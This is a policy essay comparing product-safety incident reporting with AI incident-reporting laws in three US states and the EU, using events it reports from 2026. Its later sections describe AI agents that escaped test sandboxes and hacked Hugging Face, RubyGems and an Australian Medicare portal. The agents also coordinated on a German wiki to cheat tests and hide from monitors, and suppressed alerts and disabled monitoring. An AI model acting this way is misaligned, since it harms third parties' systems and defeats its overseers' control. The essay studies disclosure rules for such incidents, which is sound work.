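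In June 2003 a Guidant subsidiary pleaded guilty to ten felonies and agreed to pay $92.4 million after failing to report more than 2,600 malfunctions of a device for repairing swollen arteries. In 2004 Guidant was still supplying hospitals with defibrillators that it knew could short-circuit, and it later admitted failing to notify FDA of a correction. The earlier penalty, equal to 2.5 per cent of Guidant's annual revenue, evidently did not prevent the second offence, though one repeat offender is not enough to show that fines never work.

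### Too many reports, or too few questions

Heavier penalties could also make reports less useful. If filing a report costs $1,000 and failing to file a required one always brings a $27,874 fine, a firm will file whenever it sees more than about a one in 28 chance that the event is reportable. Regulators would then receive many unimportant reports, and they already struggle to read the ones they have.

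*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) argues that high fines for failing to report suspected money laundering can lead banks to report so much that investigators cannot pick out the serious cases. It suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would be risky in product safety because early signs of a defect are often marginal, and a fee would discourage marginal reports.

Heavy penalties could also discourage firms from looking for problems. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that a firm that monitors its employees may prevent some offences but also makes the authorities more likely to discover the rest. Suppose an internal inquiry raises the chance of detection from 5 to 20 per cent. With a $1 billion penalty, the inquiry adds $150 million to the firm's expected cost if it then stays silent. A larger penalty discourages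 inquiry more, unless the firm expects to report what it finds.

NHTSA's rules give managers less reason to stay ignorant of what their engineers have found. According to the eCFR, the agency may treat a firm as knowing whatever any of its employees knows, even if those employees never told each other or their managers. It may also consider whether the firm trained its staff and audited its own reporting. The rules do not help, however, if the engineers never ran the relevant tests.

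### Whistleblower awards

Awards to insiders raise the chance of detection rather than the size of the penalty. In the original example, raising that chance from 20 to 50 per cent would cut the penalty needed to deter from $1 billion to $400 million. Insiders may also know things that an inspector would not think to look for.

Since 2015, employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers have been able to claim 10 to 30 per cent of the money NHTSA collects when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. To qualify, they may have to raise the problem inside the company first, unless they reasonably feared retaliation.

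NHTSA made its first whistleblower award in November 2021. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, had told the agency in 2016 that the company was mishandling engine defects. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia later agreed to penalties of $210 million, $81 million of it in cash. Kim received the maximum 30 per cent of the cash, or just over $24 million. Few engineers earn that much in a career, but he had lost his job and waited five years for the money.

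Because the award is a share of the penalty, a low limit on fines limits what an insider can gain. Under the later scheme, General Motors' $35 million fine in 2014 would have earned an insider at most $10.5 million. Awards may also tempt an employee to wait until a problem is serious enough to bring a large penalty, although waiting risks losing the award to a colleague.

Insiders at drug and device companies can sometimes use the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Dinesh Thakur received about $48.6 million for exposing Ranbaxy's false data. The law applies only where a firm has defrauded the government, for example by selling defective products to a public health programme, so it would seldom help someone who knew about a dangerous dehumidifier. Since 2008, federal law has protected employees from retaliation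 for reporting consumer-product hazards, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission has no programme to reward them.

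## What frontier AI developers hold and what the law makes them report

Frontier AI developers run their most capable models mainly on computers that they own or rent, so they have a record of almost everything those models do. They receive each request as the customer sends it, whereas a drug company may never hear about a patient's heart attack. AI developers therefore have more evidence about their products in use than Merck or Guidant had, but the law requires them to give regulators very little of it.

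### What only the developer has

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| User conversations | Whether people are getting help with weapons, fraud or self-harm |
| Agent action records (commands, websites visited, files changed) | How an AI agent got around a restriction, and whether it hid what it was doing |
| Misuse flags and account bans | How often people attempt something dangerous, and how often the filters catch them |
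| Internal test results | What a model can do before release, and which safeguards failed |
| Incident files | What staff knew about a failure, and when |
| Knowledge of unreleased models | How far the developer's best model is ahead of anything the public can examine |

Usage logs consist of conversations and records of agent actions. They also contain the total number of requests a developer's models handled, which only the developer knows and which is needed to calculate how often a problem occurs.

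In late 2025, developers' published policies set fixed retention periods mainly for conversations. OpenAI normally removed a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. Anthropic kept Claude conversations for up to five years if the user allowed it to train on them. If its filters flagged a conversation for breaking its rules, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. Developers have published much less about how long they keep test results, incident files and records of the agents they use internally.

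Short retention periods protect users' privacy, but evidence can be deleted before anyone knows it is needed. A user might ask a model about a toxin in January, delete the conversation and use the toxin in June. Unless a filter flagged the conversation, the developer will probably have erased it by March. A court can order a developer to keep conversations, as a federal judge ordered OpenAI to do in May 2025 for a copyright lawsuit, but only after someone has sued. Drug companies, by contrast, must keep their records of adverse events for 10 years.

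Developers publish some of this material voluntarily. In a late 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had issued regular reports on malicious uses of their models, and that Anthropic also published the number of accounts it had banned. These reports are useful, but the firms choose which cases to include. The number of bans is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when misuse grows and when the filters improve.

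The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, including some specific to AI safety, and that it had withdrawn a model when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it is unclear how much they have shared.

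### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, follow on 1 January 2027. All three apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

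- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

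A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

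These thresholds are high for a duty that only requires filling in a form. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable. By comparison, device makers must report a malfunction that injured nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury.

SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers theft of weights that leads only to property damage. An employee responsible for managing such risks may therefore be protected when warning the state's attorney general about a danger the company has no duty to report.

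| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts it | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
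| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For other incidents, the difference in what starts the deadline may matter more than the number of days. Under California's law, a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers had decided the event was one, much as carmakers have time to decide whether a fault is a safety defect. The wording of New York's and Illinois's laws makes that argument harder.

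The incident report can be very short. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. California's and Illinois's reporting forms have the same four items. None of them is a log or a test result. If the developer learns more later, it may amend its report but does not have to. New York's office can write rules and may consider requiring more information after an incident.

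The public will not see the reports, because all three states exempt them from freedom of information requests. Officials will publish only annual summaries of anonymised, aggregated information. If a state receives one or two reports in a year, officials may have to leave out nearly everything of interest to avoid identifying the developer. Officials can pass individual reports to other parts of government, including federal agencies.

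The fines are low. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, notes that New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million but cut them before the law took effect. In California and New York, the fines for not reporting apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any firm that could receive one. By comparison, the limit for a carmaker that hides a defect is about $139 million.

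### The European Union's duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

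However, the act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. A system is the product built around a trained model, such as a chatbot or an agent. This definition suits makers of finished products, such as a hospital's diagnostic software. It works less well when the reporting duty falls on the provider of a model that thousands of other firms have built into their own products, because the provider may not know what those products did.

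The definition also lists the results that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to how providers can comply with the act, interprets the duty more widely. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, summarises its deadlines.

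| Type of incident | Deadline under the Code | Listed in the act's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |

The Code also requires a much fuller report than the American laws do. According to Kodama and Chen, the report must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the corrective measures taken or recommended. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

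OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show the Commission that it complies with the act by other adequate means. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Would either regime have covered the Hugging Face breach?

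In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its agents' role five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the event with the definition the three states share and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Only California's law was in force at the time. The table extends the comparison to the EU.

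| Rule | What it requires | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, first three categories | Death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale | No |
| State laws, deception category | Deceptive techniques against the developer | Arguably |
| | Subverting its controls or monitoring | Probably |
| | Not in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Probably |
| | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |
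| EU AI Act | An AI system | Probably |
| | A model that the act covers | Uncertain |
| | One of the listed harms | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | Probably |

The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, since they reached the internet from an environment meant to be offline. It is harder to establish whether they did so deceptively. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and one could argue that they had simply used every available means to complete their task. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company, so that exception probably did not apply.

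Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses. They may have conceded too much. The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents appear to have done both. The law requires only that the deception demonstrate an increased risk, not that a catastrophe follow. But a developer that preferred not to report could argue in good faith that this element was not met, and the developer would decide whether to report.

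They also objected that the definition assumes the wrong order of events. An official would need a detailed investigation to know whether an agent had been deceptive or had shown an increased risk of catastrophe, but the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. Even a compulsory report would not have had to explain how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, or whether its agents had done anything similar before.

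In the EU, the distinction between models and systems probably would not have helped OpenAI, because an agent that runs commands and browses the internet is more than a model alone. Whether the act covered the two models involved is less certain, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and one of the two was unreleased. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, though it ran the model in the test without the usual filters against dangerous hacking requests.

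The breach does not clearly fall under any of the harms listed in the act, unless the damage to Hugging Face counts as serious harm to property. It fits much better in the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which OpenAI would have had five days to report. But a voluntary code cannot add to the legal definition, and in July the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for ignoring it.

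OpenAI may have reported the breach to California or the AI Office anyway. California keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders could not have found out by asking the state for a copy.

### Internal deployment

Many of the American rules apply only when a developer "deploys" a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. The developer must then publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. Internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, does not trigger this requirement, even if thousands of staff and agents use the model for months before release. Developers are likely to be the first users of their best models and may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face test.

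The critical safety incident rules cover internal models, but only for the four types of incident. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by itself, but in New York and Illinois the state's office or agency must agree to it.

These summaries may not reach the people who could use them. SB 53 lets officials forward incident reports to the federal government but does not list the internal-use summaries among the things they can forward, and the law limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois's law has similar terms. New York's law allows its office to share both the reports and the summaries. Arnold and Llerena found such restrictions confusing, since federal security officials would want to hear about a surprising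 discovery about an unreleased model. Similarly, the FAA's training officials did not know the truth about MCAS because other staff who had received it from Boeing did not share it with them, although no law prevented them from doing so.

### Firms that assess little have little to report

Under a duty to summarise "any assessment", a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warned that a reporting duty triggered by risk assessments encourages firms to skip assessments or do them badly if there are no minimum standards for them. This is a version of a problem Polinsky and Shavell described, that compulsory disclosure makes testing less attractive.

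The problem is worse for deception, which a developer can discover only by watching for it. Suppose two developers use identical agents, each of which deceives its developer in a reportable way 20 times a year. One developer reviews every agent's actions and the other reviews a random 5 per cent. If reviewers catch every deception they examine, the first developer will report 20 incidents and the second will report one on average. A state official comparing the two counts would think the careful developer's agents were 20 times as dangerous.

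The state laws partly address this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined. But developers write the frameworks themselves and can promise as little as they like, provided they cover each required topic.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must be independent and will check compliance with the law's framework requirements. The auditor should be able to see whether a developer carried out the assessments it promised. But an audit might not establish whether the developer reported every incident it should have, because incident reporting is in a separate part of the act.

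### The Midas Project's complaint

OpenAI's safety frameworks have already led to public disputes. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under this framework, OpenAI will give each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

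The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, complained in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview or full release of GPT-5.6, or for GPT-6 Astra. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that SB 53 leaves the rules entirely to the company but requires the company to follow them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of these models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra at the highest level for cyber risk. It called that policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. On this view, OpenAI had done the assessments but reported them under the older policy.

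That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, which the older policy covers, but much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework and publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under it. If OpenAI did not assess these models for loss of control, it seems to have broken its own promise, and if it did, it should have published a summary. OpenAI might be able to point to relevant tests elsewhere in its publications, and no court has ruled on the complaint.

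The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had treated as a high cyber risk. The group claimed that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's Preparedness Framework required for such a model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the group had misread the policy, although it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Outsiders could not easily check that judgement because it rested partly on OpenAI's own tests.

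The Midas Project could make both complaints because anyone can read a published framework and look for what is missing from a model's documentation. Outsiders have no similar way to notice an unreported incident. The group also cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can seek the fines, which would total at most $3 million for three violations.

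## How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

Several times in 2026, AI agents that developers were testing got into other people's computer systems. The developers had logs of what the agents did, but outsiders sometimes noticed first. The table covers five of these episodes. RubyGems distributes code written in the Ruby programming language, DseWiki is a little-used German wiki for programmers, and the Medicare portal publishes statistics about Australia's national health insurance.

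| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the developer knew | When the victim learned who was responsible | When a government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | From 11 May | RubyGems saw the attack, and outside researchers traced it to OpenAI | Unclear | Apparently not before September | Unclear | 11 September |
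| DseWiki (OpenAI) | From May | Outside researchers, in late August | Weeks before 4 September, according to unnamed sources | Unclear | By 7 September (European Commission) | 4 September |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | Late September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 21 July | Unclear | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |

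The dates on which regulators learned of the incidents are the hardest to establish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki but would not say when. The next table gives the delays that can be calculated.

| Incident | From the event to the developer's knowledge | From the developer's knowledge to the victim's | From the event to the public's knowledge of who was responsible |
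|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest breach | Unclear | Unclear | 91 to 120 days |
| RubyGems | Unclear | Unclear | 123 days |
| DseWiki | Unclear | Unclear | 96 to 126 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | About 14 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | At most 1 day | 10 days |

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It disclosed this the next day, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Broadband Breakfast.

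These dates suggest late detection. OpenAI took nine days to identify its agents, but spoke within a day of doing so. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. California's attorney general alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped from their test environment. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether it missed the signs, which would be negligent, or ignored them, which would be closer to the deliberate ignorance that Wagner described among chemical makers.

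OpenAI had far more logs than its staff could read. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data with AI models running on about 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The volume helps explain how a firm can have evidence without knowing it, but it only partly excuses OpenAI, which decided how many agents to run and how closely to watch them.

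The logs may also be incomplete. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which makers of airbags and defibrillators never had to deal with in their products.

### The Medicare portal and the 29 days

The best-documented delay is the Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of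 the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone the gap is 83 days.)

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning the agency whose system its agent had entered. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he apologised and said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". His explanation is plausible, but 29 days is a long time to investigate first. American consumer-product rules normally allow an unsure firm 10 working days, about half as long. OpenAI withheld evidence in the sense that it delayed giving it to the agency for four weeks.

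In OpenAI's favour, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI could probably have kept quiet, whereas Guidant sent its letter to doctors when a newspaper was about to publish. OpenAI's email came only five days after the company, under pressure from the press, had publicly promised more openness about such incidents, but the timing may be a coincidence because the review was already under way.

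The Australian government then added to the delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Security staff confirmed the problem on 15 September, rated its impact as "low" and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until 19 September. As with MCAS, one office was told but the information was slow to reach others who needed it, though here it took nine days rather than years.

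Officials were also reluctant to publicise the breach. Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it "without mutual agreement". The public learned of the breach in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York.

### What outside researchers found

DseWiki is the case that most resembles deliberate withholding. OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board for about two months to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from monitors. In late August, researchers from the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit, found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

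Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that attempts to widen OpenAI's internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false, according to *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, NDTV's copy of the Reuters story. OpenAI also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

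These sources are anonymous, but the wiki's records offer some support. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses looked at the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, a day after the Reuters story. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026), the company argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the agents' activity.

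If the anonymous accounts are right, OpenAI withheld the incident from the public, and possibly from Congress. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. OpenAI may not have withheld anything from the European Commission, depending on when the company's report arrived.

The RubyGems case cannot yet be judged. The service noticed the attack at once and suspended new registrations, but it did not know who was behind it. On 11 September the Nightingale researchers published their reasons for blaming OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reported that the researchers understood from people around RubyGems that OpenAI had never told the service about its agents' role.

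*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) argues that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems, and calls both possibilities bad. The first would be late detection and the second withholding. OpenAI's review had found the Medicare incident by 12 August, so it was capable of detecting such events, but with billions of runs to search, it could easily have found that June incident before the RubyGems attack in May.

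An earlier warning might have been useful because the agents had tried to steal users' credentials through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until more than two months later. RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. OpenAI called the agents' tasks "benign" and said the agents had used the platform to retrieve public information.

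Outsiders could make both discoveries only because the agents had left public traces, many under names containing "OpenAI" or "oai", whereas the Medicare breach left none. Even with these traces, the researchers could not work out why the agents had attacked RubyGems, because they could not see the rest of the agents' activity. RubyGems could not determine whether AI agents had created the malicious packages.

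### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. Meta also said that its systems had hacked into places they should not have. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months after they happened.

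The developers may have spent those months detecting the incidents, delaying notice of them, or both. Finding out would require knowing when each developer first understood what its agents had done. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no incidents involving the country's government websites, which is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched as hard as OpenAI did.

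### California's lawsuit

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of a wider inquiry (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said then that it looked forward to providing information. The state sued the company on 16 November.

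California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The main legal claims are that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance.

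OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its agents' behaviour and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

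IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 cases are ones OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have affected nobody outside the company. OpenAI had told the Australian inquiry in October that it had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents, but one incident can involve several organisations, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The figure of 80 also can't be converted into a useful rate, because OpenAI was searching billions of runs and the figure counts only the losses of control it had found and reported.

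The accusation about the subpoenas is easier to assess. The state knows what OpenAI sent it, so its description of the documents is probably accurate. OpenAI may still have acted lawfully, because companies often have legitimate objections to a subpoena and negotiate over what to produce. To decide whether it withheld evidence unlawfully, a judge would have to see what OpenAI left out and why.

The state is asking for civil penalties of up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the maximum would be $400,000. The court might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. An order to change its testing or give up profits would probably matter more to OpenAI.

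### The Tumbler Ridge chat records

Deciding whether to disclose usage logs is harder when they contain a customer's private conversations. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, and in February 2026 she carried out a mass shooting in the town. OpenAI gave her chat records to the police afterwards. It has said the banned account did not show the credible or imminent planning that would have led it to alert them earlier.

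British Columbia sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in a federal court in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had also refused to give the province the chat records (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). OpenAI responded that it remained committed to working with governments and the police. No court has tested the allegations.

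Privacy is a serious reason not to call the police whenever a conversation looks alarming. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms, more than 100 for every real one. Human reviewers could dismiss most of these, but they would still have to read the private conversations of thousands of innocent people, some of whom were writing fiction or asking for help. People who expect a visit from the police may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including those it might have talked out of doing harm.

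Users can also object on privacy grounds to keeping the records at all. Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, objected to the 2025 court order to preserve deleted conversations. He said he had sometimes sent ChatGPT "highly sensitive personal and commercial information" and called the order mass surveillance. Judge Ona Wang rejected this argument because the company would keep the data only for the limited purposes of a lawsuit, according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted.

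These arguments are much weaker after a shooting. OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's conversations, and giving the records to British Columbia would expose her and anyone she had mentioned, rather than thousands of users. A court could also restrict who sees them. OpenAI does have an ordinary legal reason to refuse, since companies rarely give evidence to an opponent before a court requires it.

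OpenAI did not withhold the records from the police after the shooting, but it has withheld them from the provincial government, which wants to know how ChatGPT replied. They may eventually come out through discovery in the lawsuits. In September OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The shooting did happen there, but OpenAI's decision not to call the police was made in the United States.

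### What OpenAI volunteered

OpenAI has also published a good deal voluntarily. On 16 September it released six reports on models that had behaved in unintended ways, such as concealing mistakes or uploading files to the internet without permission. One of the incidents had happened eleven months earlier, in October 2025. OpenAI conceded that its past disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*.

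The reports came with a framework for future disclosures. Any employee can flag an incident, and senior safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out the timetable.

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs larger investigation, for instance because it affects a third party | No fixed timetable |

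According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone into the last group. The firm deadlines therefore apply mainly to incidents that stayed inside the company. In the slower cases, OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible", and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that it would now notify affected organisations immediately. But when OpenAI published the six reports on 16 September, it did not mention the Medicare breach, which it had known about for at least five weeks. There is a reasonable case for that omission, since Services Australia had taken the portal offline only the day before and publishing sooner could have shown other attackers where to look.

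After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI went further and let three outside researchers examine its records, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's report of 26 August described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own servers. None of the manufacturers in the earlier cases is known to have opened its records to outside researchers within weeks of an accident.

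However, OpenAI set the terms of the review. Nolan reports that the researchers had only a few days at its offices and that the review covered roughly the week of the breach. It left out a separate attack that continued after that week, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said groups like METR depend on developers for access and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it.

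The review's limited scope excluded DseWiki, where agents had also used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. METR's researchers had access to OpenAI's logs, but did not mention DseWiki when they published their findings on Hugging Face. The Nightingale researchers found it at about the same time without any such access.

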